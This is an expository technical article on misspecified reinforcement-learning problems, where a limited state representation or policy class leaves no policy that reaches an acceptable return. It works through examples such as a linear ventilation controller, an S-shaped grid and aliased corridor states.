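# Misspecified reinforcement-learning problems: when a limited state representation leaves no acceptable policy

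## States, representations and the policies an agent can express

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent is never told which action was right, but it receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Before training, an engineer decides what description of the situation the agent will receive and what kind of formula will turn that description into an action. Together these choices limit the behaviour that training can produce. Sometimes a good way of acting exists outside that limit. No amount of training can then find it, and the problem as the engineer posed it is *misspecified*. Defining this precisely requires the field's standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process.

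### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task that takes place in steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s from a set S and chooses an action a from a set A. It then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a) and receives the reward r(s,a,s′). The MDP also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A start distribution p₀ gives the probability that the task begins in each state.

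A state is Markov if it and the current action alone determine the probabilities of what comes next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. In Go, the stones on the board are not a complete state, because the rules forbid repetition and the legal moves therefore depend on earlier positions too. For this reason, the network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was given the current board, the seven boards before it, and the colour of the player to move.

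The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The discount can change which behaviour is best. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, an agent repeatedly chooses to go left or right from a single decision point, then comes back to it. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. The discounted total is 1/(1−γ²) for always going left and 2γ/(1−γ²) for always going right. With γ = 0.9, these are about 5.3 and 9.5, so going right is better. With γ = 0, they are 1 and 0, so going left is better, and at γ = 0.5 the two are equal.

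A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The *action-value function* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Values at neighbouring states constrain one another through the Bellman equation:

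V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)]

The value of a state under a policy π is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The policy's overall score is the average of these values over the start distribution p₀: J(π) = Σₛ p₀(s)V^π(s).

### A best policy for every state at once

In a finite MDP with γ below 1, an agent cannot raise its best achievable return by remembering how it reached a state or by acting at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves what he calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs": a single deterministic policy that uses only the current state achieves the highest possible return from every starting state, even when compared with policies that use the entire history of states and actions.

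The proof is short enough to sketch. Take any table V of guessed values, one number per state, and define an operation T that updates every entry:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Applying T to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single table V*, which T leaves unchanged. A policy that chooses a maximizing action in each state has V* as its value function. A policy with memory cannot do better. If it acts for one step from s and then collects V* at the state where it arrives, it gets at most V*(s), because the same actions are available in s whatever its memory contains. The same bound holds for any number of steps, and discounting shrinks the final V* term to zero as that number grows.

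The argument depends on the agent being able to choose its action in each state separately. The update at s involves only the policy's choice at s, so the agent can improve its action in one state without giving up anything in another. The argument fails when two states have to share a single choice. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) contrasts MDPs in this respect with problems in which the agent cannot observe the state, where in general no stationary policy maximises the value of every state together. For the same reason, Grand-Clément distinguishes an *optimal* policy, which is best for one start distribution, from a *uniformly optimal* one, which is best for all of them.

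The theorem can also be stated in terms of actions. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that always picks an action with the highest Q* is called *greedy* with respect to Q*, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the result that any such policy is optimal. An agent that knows Q* can therefore act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities.

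J* is the best return that any policy with access to the full state can achieve. By the theorem, some deterministic, memoryless policy achieves it.

### Features, function approximation and the policy class

In a small problem, the agent can store its policy as a table with one entry per state, and a table can represent any policy. Large problems have too many states to store or solve this way. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. An agent that works from camera images will also almost never see the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

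The usual remedy is *function approximation*. The engineer replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, far fewer of them than there are states. The inputs to the formula are *features*, numbers that summarise the state. For a mobile robot, they might be its location, remaining battery charge and recent sonar readings. A linear formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so it can respond to combinations of them. In either case, changing one weight alters the output for many states at once. This lets the agent generalise, but it also means the agent can no longer choose its action in each state independently.

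The *representation* is the map from true states to the policy's inputs. The *policy class* Π is the set of policies that the representation and the formula can express under some setting of the weights.

For example, a ventilation controller might open or shut a vent to bring a room closer to a target temperature, using three binary features. x₁ is 1 if the room is too warm and 0 if it is too cold, x₂ is 1 if the outdoor air is warmer than the target and 0 if it is colder, and x₃ is 1 if there is smoke outside and 0 otherwise. The vent should open only when there is no smoke and the outdoor air would correct the room's temperature. The controller uses a linear rule that opens the vent if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b > 0 and shuts it otherwise. To behave correctly when there is no smoke, the weights must satisfy four inequalities.

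| Room | Outdoor air | Right action | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| too cold | cold | shut | b ≤ 0 |
| too warm | cold | open | w₁ + b > 0 |
| too cold | warm | open | w₂ + b > 0 |
| too warm | warm | shut | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

The two "open" conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and the two "shut" conditions add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so the right policy is not in Π, even though the three features contain all the information the controller needs. Three binary features give eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies, of which the linear rule can express 104.

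Suppose that the eight situations are equally likely, that each episode consists of one decision, and that a right decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Then J* = 1. The best linear rule is wrong in one of the eight situations. One such rule opens the vent only when the room is too warm, the outdoor air is cold and there is no smoke, which gives J(π) = 0.875. Let τ be the lowest acceptable return, which depends on the use. For a storeroom, τ might be 0.8, and this rule would be acceptable. For an operating theatre, τ might be 0.95, and no setting of the weights would be acceptable.

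The limit comes from the features and the formula together. If the engineer adds the product x₁x₂ as a fourth feature, the rule stays linear in its weights and can express the right policy, with weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the original features, −2 on the product, and b = −0.5. Sutton and Barto give a similar example for value functions, in which a pole must be balanced on a moving cart. A high angular velocity is bad when the pole leans far over and good when the pole is righting itself, so a linear formula with separate features for angle and velocity cannot represent the value of the state. Adding a product feature lets the formula account for this interaction.

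The choice of features and formula can matter a good deal. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, contained two policies trained to predict the moves of human players. In Sutton and Barto's case study, a deep network matched 57% of expert moves, while a linear policy over small patterns of stones matched 24.2%. The designers wanted the linear policy because it was faster, taking 2 microseconds per move against the network's 3 milliseconds. The two policies differed in both features and formula, so one cannot attribute the gap to either alone. Agreement with experts is also not the same as return.

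### Observations and memory

Besides the information an engineer deliberately leaves out when picking features, an agent also lacks whatever its sensors cannot detect. A robot's camera, for example, does not show what is behind a wall. A *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines a POMDP as an MDP together with a set of *observations* and a probability for each observation that depends on the underlying state and the action. The agent receives the observation but never the state itself.

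Sutton and Barto point out that if a formula ignores some part of the state, the effect is the same as if the agent could not observe that part. Their theoretical results for function approximation therefore apply without change to partially observed problems. However, a formula over the current input cannot supply a memory of earlier inputs.

Policies then differ in what they may use:

- A *full-state policy* chooses from the true state s. In a partially observed problem the agent cannot follow such a policy, but J* still serves as a yardstick.
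- A *history policy* chooses from all the observations and actions so far.
- A *memoryless policy* chooses from the current observation alone.

A history policy can do whatever a memoryless one can, since it may ignore the past. Neither can exceed J*, because the theorem for MDPs already covers policies with unlimited memory and full access to the state. How far each falls below J* depends on the problem. Badings and colleagues give a small example of *aliasing*, in which two states produce the same observation, "blue", but need different actions. An agent that has some memory, or that picks its action at random whenever it observes blue, can still be certain of reaching its target eventually, but an agent that always takes the same action on blue cannot.

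Histories grow without end, so agents need to compress them. One exact summary is the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each step. Treating beliefs as states turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, though one with infinitely many states. The update requires full knowledge of the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent rarely has. A cruder method gives the policy the last k observations and actions. This enlarges Π but does not guarantee that k steps are enough.

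### Two ways of learning a policy

*Value-based* methods learn how good each action is and derive the policy from that. The best known is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a), and after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it makes the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where α is a small step size. The bracket is the difference between what the agent has just learned about the action and what it estimated before. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it takes a random one so that it keeps trying everything. With a table, and with suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 as long as the agent goes on updating every state–action pair. With a formula in place of the table this guarantee lapses, and Π shrinks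 to the policies that are greedy for some setting of the formula's weights.

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's weights θ directly. The agent estimates from experience how J would change if each weight moved slightly, then takes a small step in the direction that increases J: θ ← θ + α∇J(θ). A common form is the soft-max policy, which computes a preference for each action and chooses the action with probability proportional to e raised to that preference. Because the policy outputs probabilities, the method can settle on a policy that randomises, which Q-learning has no natural way to do. However, it still searches only the policies in Π. If the ventilator's controller used a soft-max policy with preferences linear in the three original features, gradient ascent could bring its expected return arbitrarily close to 0.875 but no higher, whatever the starting point.

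## What makes a problem misspecified

The ventilation controller with three features and a linear rule is adequate for a storeroom but not for an operating theatre, where no setting of its weights reaches the required return of 0.95. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2016), in *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)*, call a case like the operating theatre a *misspecified problem*. They give two slightly different definitions of the term.

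In the paper's abstract, a problem is misspecified if "the representation cannot express any policy with acceptable performance". The introduction describes how someone has to translate a *target problem*, the real-world task whose outcome matters to them, into a *problem description*, which consists of the states, features, actions, rewards and form of policy that the learning algorithm works with. The problem is misspecified if an optimal solution to the description is inadequate in the target problem.

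The definition in the introduction is the broader of the two. Let J(π) be the return of a policy in the target problem, as before, and let Ĵ(π) be its return under the description. At best, training finds π̂, the policy in Π with the highest Ĵ. The problem is misspecified under the broad definition if J(π̂) < τ, and under the narrow one if J(π) < τ for every π in Π. Since π̂ is in Π, any problem that meets the narrow definition also meets the broad one.

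A description can also lead to an unacceptable policy when Π contains an acceptable one. Suppose the engineer gives the ventilation controller the product feature x₁x₂, so that Π contains the right policy, but writes a reward that depends only on temperature. The optimal policy for that description opens the vent in two of the four smoky situations. Its return in the target problem is 6/8 = 0.75, which is too low even for the storeroom, although Π contains a policy with a return of 1. A description with the wrong dynamics can fail in the same way. In such cases the engineer has to correct the rewards or the dynamics, and a larger Π would not help. From here on, "misspecified problem" has only the narrow meaning.

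As a formula, the condition is

sup over π in Π of J(π) < τ ≤ J*

The left-hand side uses a supremum rather than a maximum because some policy classes approach a return without attaining it, as the soft-max controller does with 0.875. The right-hand inequality is not in the 2016 wording, but it is needed. Without it, a task that no policy could do acceptably would count as misspecified, even though the representation did not cause the failure.

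The distance from the supremum to J* is the *approximation gap*. A problem is misspecified exactly when the acceptable return τ lies between these two values. More data does not shrink the gap, because neither the supremum nor J* depends on data.

### The S-shaped world

Mankowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent in an S-shaped corridor. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to go round two bends to reach a goal at the top right, but its state representation permits only policies that move in a straight line.

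A small grid version gives a numerical example. The grid has three rows of five cells, one above the other. One cell joins the bottom row to the middle row at the right-hand end, and another joins the middle row to the top row at the left-hand end. The agent can try to step up, down, left or right, and walls stop it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The shortest route goes right, up, left, up and right again. It takes 16 steps, so J* = 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86.

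A straight-line policy always moves in the same direction, so Π contains only four policies. Going right takes the agent to the end of the bottom row, where it stays. The other three directions leave it where it started. All four policies have a return of exactly 0. The problem is therefore misspecified for any τ above 0 and up to 0.86, and training cannot find an acceptable policy in Π.

The engineer might let the policy choose among the four directions at random, using the same set of probabilities in every cell. Mankowitz and colleagues use policies of this kind in several experiments. The agent then wanders and eventually reaches the goal. The best probabilities are roughly 37% right, 32% left, 31% up and 0% down, which give a return of about 0.33. This improves on 0, but the problem is still misspecified for a user who needs 0.5.

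If the engineer instead cuts the corridor into its five straight stretches and gives each stretch its own direction, the agent can take the 16-step route. Mankowitz and colleagues build their repair method on this observation. But having several pieces to combine is not enough if one of them is bad. The earlier paper *Bootstrapping Skills* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2015) describes an S-shaped world with five ready-made movements, where the agent cannot reach the goal because one of the movements leads away from it.

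### What the verdict depends on

Whether a problem is misspecified depends first on τ, which varies from user to user. Mankowitz and colleagues attach no number to "acceptable", but in their theory a policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible from every state. A user who adopts this relative standard can set τ = J* − ε, and the problem is then misspecified exactly when the approximation gap is larger than ε. Other users have an absolute standard, such as a legal limit or the performance of their current system.

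τ is also a threshold on an average. A policy that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth has an expected return of 9. It passes a τ of 8, but it would not suit someone who needs at least 8 in nearly every episode. For such cases, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2017), in *Situationally Aware Options*, train the agent to maximise the probability that its total reward passes a threshold. One could define misspecification for that objective too, and the verdict could differ.

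Whether a problem is misspecified also depends on how often each situation occurs. A linear rule for the ventilation controller can get all the smoky situations and any three of the four smoke-free ones right, but never all four. The best linear rule gets only the rarest smoke-free situation wrong, so the highest return is 1 minus the probability of that situation. With eight equally likely situations, this is 0.875. In a town where the outdoor air is almost never warmer than the target temperature, it is close to 1, and a linear rule with the same three features would be acceptable for the operating theatre.

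The remaining choice is the policy to compare against. J* belongs to a policy that sees the full state, which the agent may have no means of seeing. Let J_H be the best return of any policy that uses everything the agent has observed and done so far. Then

sup over π in Π of J(π) ≤ J_H ≤ J*

and it makes a practical difference on which side of J_H the threshold falls.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which the agent's history contains the information it needs, but a memoryless policy cannot use it. The agent moves along an endless row of numbered cells, and in each cell one of two actions is right. The right action earns +1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the wrong action earns −1 and sends it back to cell 1. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which is one of two, so there are four deterministic memoryless policies.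 The best of them earns +1, +1, −1 repeatedly, for a return of (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), or about 4.0 when γ = 0.9. Randomising makes little difference, according to a Monte Carlo estimate in the paper. The environment is deterministic, so an agent that remembers its past actions always knows which cell it is in and can earn +1 at every step, for a return of 10. With τ = 8, the problem is therefore misspecified for memoryless policies, and adding memory is enough to fix it.

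In another problem, an agent has to guess the colour of a face-down card and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. A policy that sees the full state, including the card's colour, has a return of 1. If the two colours are equally likely, every policy that uses only the available information has a return of 0.5. With τ = 0.8, this problem is also misspecified, but changing the policy's memory or formula will not help because the agent needs a new sensor. If a coin toss after the guess decided the colour, the colour would not be part of the state. J* would then be 0.5, and the problem would be too hard rather than misspecified.

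Some researchers use neither J* nor J_H as their benchmark. In imitation learning, an agent learns by copying an expert, but the policy class may not contain any policy that behaves as the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) therefore aims to match the best *realizable* policy, meaning the best one in the class. This is a sensible target for an algorithm, which cannot do better than its class allows. It would be useless for testing whether the class is adequate, because every class meets a standard set by its own best policy.

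### Is every approximation misspecified?

One objection is that every problem is misspecified. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, remarks that an agent's model of its environment is "nearly always" unable to represent the true one, a situation known as "small agent, big world". If every approximate representation is misspecified to some degree, the term does not distinguish one problem that uses such a representation from another.

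A representation can be incomplete without reducing the return. The ventilation controller does not know the exact temperature, the time of day or the colour of the walls, but with the product feature it still acts perfectly. For single decisions, Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, calls a representation adequate if the best decision rule that uses it does exactly as well as the best rule that uses the full history. This standard is very strict, because it sets τ equal to J_H, yet a representation can meet it after discarding much of the history. The only requirement is that histories that look alike to the agent share a best action. Huang adds that adequacy is always relative to a task and an environment.

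The threshold τ completes the answer to the objection. Most representations have an approximation gap above zero, and the gap can be large or small, but τ either falls inside it or does not. The objection is still partly right when nobody can say what τ should be. Calling such a problem misspecified expresses little more than disappointment, and it is more informative to state the size of the gap.

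### Why engineers limit the representation on purpose

Mankowitz and colleagues point out that a representation is sometimes poor by accident, because the experts who supply the features may not fully understand the target problem or may not understand reinforcement learning. They also give reasons for preferring a limited representation.

One reason to limit the state representation is to avoid overfitting, in which the agent learns accidents of its training data. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, studied how the length of the history an agent uses affects its return. Their randomly generated problems had five hidden states, two actions and five observations. An agent that uses only the latest observation has 2⁵ = 32 possible deterministic policies. If it also uses the previous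 observation and action, it has 50 possible inputs and 2⁵⁰ policies, about 10¹⁵. With three observations it has 500 inputs and 2⁵⁰⁰ policies. When the agent had only a few recorded episodes to learn from, the shortest history gave the best results, and the best length grew with the number of episodes. François-Lavet and colleagues split the shortfall in return into overfitting, which vanishes as data accumulates, and *asymptotic bias*, an approximation gap measured from J_H that remains however much data the agent has.

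Resource limits can also keep features out of the state representation. Memory and computing time restrict the number of features, a real-time system may not be able to wait for one that is slow to compute, and the sensor that a feature requires may be too expensive. Finally, adding features after an agent has learned from a large amount of data is often inefficient.

These are all good reasons to accept an approximation gap, but they are weaker when the gap contains τ, because a policy that generalises well and needs little computation is still of no use if its return is unacceptable. Mankowitz and colleagues can prefer a misspecified problem because they intend to repair it afterwards by combining several simple policies.

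### Other faults with the same name

The meaning of "misspecified" has changed even across Mankowitz's papers. In *Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016), it describes an unsatisfactory set of skills, or sub-policies, together with the rule for choosing among them. *Situationally Aware Options* applies it to a limited feature set that leads to *sub-optimal* performance, a much weaker test than unacceptable performance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the environment, when an agent trains in one version and performs poorly in an altered one, for example because the pole it has to balance is longer. The paper's remedy is to train for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics.

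**A wrong reward** is the fault in the ventilation controller that ignores smoke. During training, this fault looks quite different from a misspecified problem. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), which concerns language models trained on human feedback, observes that most work in reinforcement learning treats the reward as a direct indicator of performance. A wrong reward can reach its maximum while the outcome in the target problem is poor, whereas a correct reward in a misspecified problem stalls below τ.

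Some agents learn a dynamics model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and then compute the best policy for that model. *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) calls a class of models misspecified if it cannot exactly capture the true dynamics. The paper shows that when the class is misspecified, the model with the best predictions does not always yield the best policy, even with unlimited data.

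One experiment simulates a pole on a moving cart, with a wind that pushes the pole further over the more it leans. The agent's models leave out the wind, and their only adjustable numbers are the mass of the cart and the mass and length of the pole. The experiment compares two ways of choosing among these models after 10,000 episodes of random behaviour. The standard method picks the model under which the recorded data are most likely. The proposed method picks the model whose policy has the highest return, estimated by stitching recorded steps together into artificial episodes. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and earns at most 1 per step.

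| Strength of wind | Model chosen by likelihood | Model chosen by return | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 283 | 384 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

Here Π consists of the policies that are optimal for some setting of the three numbers. Suppose the threshold τ is 300. With a wind of 0.3, the class of models is misspecified but the problem is not, because Π contains a policy that scores 385. The standard method nevertheless picks one that scores 43. Joseph and colleagues call this kind of loss *learning bias* and distinguish it from *representational bias*, which corresponds to the approximation gap. With a wind of 0.5, the problem also appears to be misspecified, since the best policy Joseph and colleagues found scores 283, while the true model gives 384. However, their step-by-step search for better models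 could have missed the best one. With a wind of 1.0, even the true model gives only 278, so the task itself is out of reach at that threshold.

The same difference appeared in a physical experiment where a plate had to stay upright against a current of water. From 45 minutes of data, the model chosen by likelihood kept the plate upright for 0.8 seconds on average. The model chosen by return, from the same class, kept it upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials.

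*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) also reports that predictive accuracy is often not correlated with the quality of the resulting actions. In Murphy's example, a small model trained to predict images may use its capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, rather than on the small moving object that the agent has to control.

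**Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning.** Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. To do this, it must assume how rewards produce behaviour, for example that the person acts optimally. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the assumed relation and g for the real one. The learner observes the behaviour g(R*) that the true reward R* produces, and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). If f and g differ, f is misspecified.

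In Sutton and Barto's choice between left and right, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives 2 a step later. Someone who values the long run with γ = 0.9 but acts on impulse, as if γ = 0, will go left. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour with γ = 0.9 will conclude that the reward for going right is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An agent trained on that inferred reward would also go left, and the person would receive a discounted total of 5.3 instead of 9.5. More observations of the same behaviour would not correct the inference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

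A wrong behavioural assumption therefore causes harm by distorting the reward. Π may well contain a policy that would have satisfied the person, but enlarging Π would not make the agent choose that policy.

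## States that look the same but need different actions

A representation that omits information the right action depends on may leave no acceptable policy. The omission can come from the sensors or the choice of features, and it causes aliasing, where different states give the policy the same input. A memoryless policy must use the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in all states that give it the same input.

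### A corridor of three identical cells

Sutton and Barto give an example small enough to solve by hand. Three cells stand in a row, with a goal to the right of the third. The agent starts in the first cell and receives an undiscounted reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. In each cell it can choose left or right. These actions work as usual in the first and third cells, except that choosing left in the first cell leaves the agent where it is. In the middle cell their effects are swapped. An agent that sees which cell it is in chooses right, left, right and reaches the goal in three steps, so J* = −3.

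The features in this example are the same in all three cells. A memoryless policy therefore comes down to a single number, the probability p of choosing right. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected returns from the three cells. The Bellman equations are

v₁ = −1 + p·v₂ + (1−p)·v₁

v₂ = −1 + p·v₁ + (1−p)·v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1−p)·v₂

The first equation gives v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives v₂ = −(3−p)/(p(1−p)), and hence

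J(p) = v₁ = −2(2−p)/(p(1−p))

The return falls without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, because an agent that always chooses left never leaves the first cell, and one that always chooses right goes back and forth between the first two. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The return there is −(6 + 4√2), or about −11.66. The best memoryless agent therefore takes, on average, almost four times as many steps as the best agent that can tell which cell it is in.

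A value-based method may not achieve even that. Suppose the agent picks one of the two actions at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the one it currently rates higher. Then p can only be 0.95 or 0.05.

| Policy | Return | Acceptable at τ = −5 | Acceptable at τ = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees its cell | −3 | yes | yes |
| right with probability 0.59 | −11.66 | no | yes |
| right with probability 0.95 | −44.2 | no | no |
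| right with probability 0.05 | −82.1 | no | no |

At τ = −5, the problem is misspecified for every memoryless policy. At τ = −20, any p between about 0.23 and 0.87 is acceptable, so the problem is not misspecified for a policy-gradient method, which can learn any probability. It is still misspecified for an agent limited to the two nearly deterministic policies.

The damage also depends on which cells look alike. The same calculation works for corridors where the agent can tell some cells apart.

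| Cells that look the same | Best memoryless policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| none | right, left, right | −3 |
| first and third | right in both, left in the middle | −3 |
| first and middle | right with probability 0.41 in both, right in the third | −6.83 |
| middle and third | right with probability 0.5 in both, right in the first | −9 |
| all three | right with probability 0.59 everywhere | −11.66 |

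Confusing the first cell with the third doesn't lower the agent's return, because it should go right in both. But the problem becomes misspecified at τ = −5 if the agent confuses either of them with the middle cell.

### Two states and one observation

Even a little aliasing can do much more harm than it does in the corridor. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows this with an example that has two actions, A and B, and two states, a and b, which produce the same observation. The right action in each state is the one that moves the agent to the other state, which is B in state a and A in state b. The right action earns R, while the wrong one earns −R and leaves the agent where it is.

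The returns below use R = 1 and γ = 0.9. A start is favourable if the policy's first action happens to be right.

| Policy | Return from a favourable start | Return from an unfavourable start |
|---|---|---|
| sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| alternates A and B | 10 | 8 |
| flips a fair coin at each step | 0 | 0 |
| always takes the same action | −8 | −10 |

An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once. The action then leads to the state in which it is wrong, and the agent stays there and loses R at every later step. Singh and colleagues draw four facts from the example:

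1. Confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The best return of a deterministic memoryless policy is R − γR/(1−γ), which falls short of the full-state return R/(1−γ) by 2γR/(1−γ), or 18R at γ = 0.9.
2. The best randomised memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than the best deterministic one. Flipping a coin gains 8R here.
3. The best randomised memoryless policy can still be arbitrarily worse than the best full-state policy. The remaining loss is 10R.
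4. The best policy can be non-stationary, meaning that its rule changes over time. Alternating between A and B returns at least 8R.

The return of 0 in the third fact is the best possible if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. If it always starts in state b, a slight bias towards A does better. Choosing A with probability 0.53 returns about 0.03R, because the small gain on the first step outweighs the small losses later. An agent that always starts in state a needs the opposite bias. These gains are far too small to affect the conclusion.

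The loss grows without bound as R increases, because R scales the reward at every step while the agent's confusion stays the same. J* also grows in proportion to R, so the loss is more informative as a fraction of J*. For any R, the coin flip earns none of the 10R available to an agent that sees the state, so the problem is misspecified for memoryless policies at any τ equal to a substantial fraction of J*. The deterministic loss, 2γR/(1−γ), is also close to the largest possible with these rewards. Returns range from −R/(1−γ) to R/(1−γ), so this loss is a fraction γ of that range, or 90% here.

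The result also does not depend on the agent getting stuck forever. Singh and colleagues point out that a small chance of leaving the state after a wrong action makes both states reachable under every policy and barely changes the returns.

### What randomness and memory recover

Randomness helps in both examples, as it does in the "blue" example from Badings and colleagues, because an agent that keeps returning to the same observation will eventually choose a different action. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* describes a maze with the same difficulty. Two cells look alike to an agent that senses only its immediate surroundings, and any fixed choice there sends it round in a loop.

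But an agent that randomises also makes mistakes in states where it would otherwise have acted correctly. Memory can prevent these mistakes. In the corridor the agent always starts in the first cell and the moves are deterministic, so an agent that counts its steps can choose right, left, right and earn −3. In the two-state example the agent only needs to remember its last action, because it is always in a after A and in b after B. It has to guess only on the first step, where a wrong guess lowers its return by at most 2R. Since R can be any size, Singh and colleagues note that even the best policy with memory can be arbitrarily worse than one with access to the state.

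Memory helps much less when the past contains little information about the present state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* gives another example, with n actions and n states that all produce the same observation. The action whose number matches the state earns 1 and sends the agent to a random state. Every other action earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. With n = 10, an agent that sees the state earns 1 per step. An agent that always takes the same action soon reaches a state where that action is wrong and earns −1 per step from then on. The best memoryless policy chooses uniformly among the ten actions and averages −0.8 per step. An agent with memory can avoid repeating an action that has just failed, but it still needs 5.5 attempts per state on average and earns about −0.64 per step. If the user needs a positive average reward, neither randomness nor memory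 is enough, and the agent needs a sensor that reveals more of the state.

Under aliasing, the best action is sometimes one that would be wrong in every state if the agent could tell the states apart. The same paper describes two states that look alike. In one, the first action brings a large reward and the second a large loss, and in the other these outcomes are swapped. A third action brings a moderate loss in both. Suppose that the reward is 10, the large loss 100 and the moderate loss 1, that the states are equally likely, and that the task ends after one choice. Any rule for choosing between the first two actions averages −45, while the third action gives −1. An agent that could tell the states apart would get 10 in either state and never use the third action.

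### When aliasing is harmless

Confusing the first and third cells of the corridor was harmless because they share a best action, as Huang requires for single decisions. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, state the condition for tasks with many steps. A variable is *policy irrelevant* if, for each combination of the other variables, some single action is optimal whatever the value of that variable. In terms of a group of states with the same input, the condition requires an action a such that

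Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a′) for every state s in the group and every action a′

If every group has an action that is optimal in all its states, the policy that takes those actions is greedy with respect to Q* and therefore optimal. The supremum over Π then equals J*, so aliasing causes no approximation gap. A policy can attain J* only if this condition holds at least for the states it reaches, because taking a suboptimal action in any of them brings its return below J*.

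Jong and Stone tested their condition on a simulated taxi in a grid of 25 squares. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drive them to another. The state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 combinations. While the passenger is waiting, the destination is irrelevant because the taxi should drive to the passenger regardless. Jong and Stone trained 25 agents independently with Q-learning and compared their estimated action values statistically. With the passenger waiting at a landmark, they found the destination irrelevant in every square. With the passenger on board, they found it relevant everywhere except in four squares at the bottom of the grid, where the layout makes driving north optimal for every destination. So a feature can be safe to omit in one part of a task and essential in another. Dropping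 the destination only while the passenger waits reduces the 500 states to 200.

If merged states share a best action, Π contains an optimal policy, but a learning algorithm may not find it. In 2006, Walsh, Li and Littman catalogued five conditions for merging states, which they review in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists them from strictest to loosest. "Planning" means computing the best policy for a smaller MDP in which each group of merged states counts as one state.

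| What merged states have in common | Planning in the merged problem | Q-learning with the merged input |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| action values under every policy | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| optimal action values, Q* | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| an optimal action and its value | optimal | may not converge, but its greedy policy is optimal |
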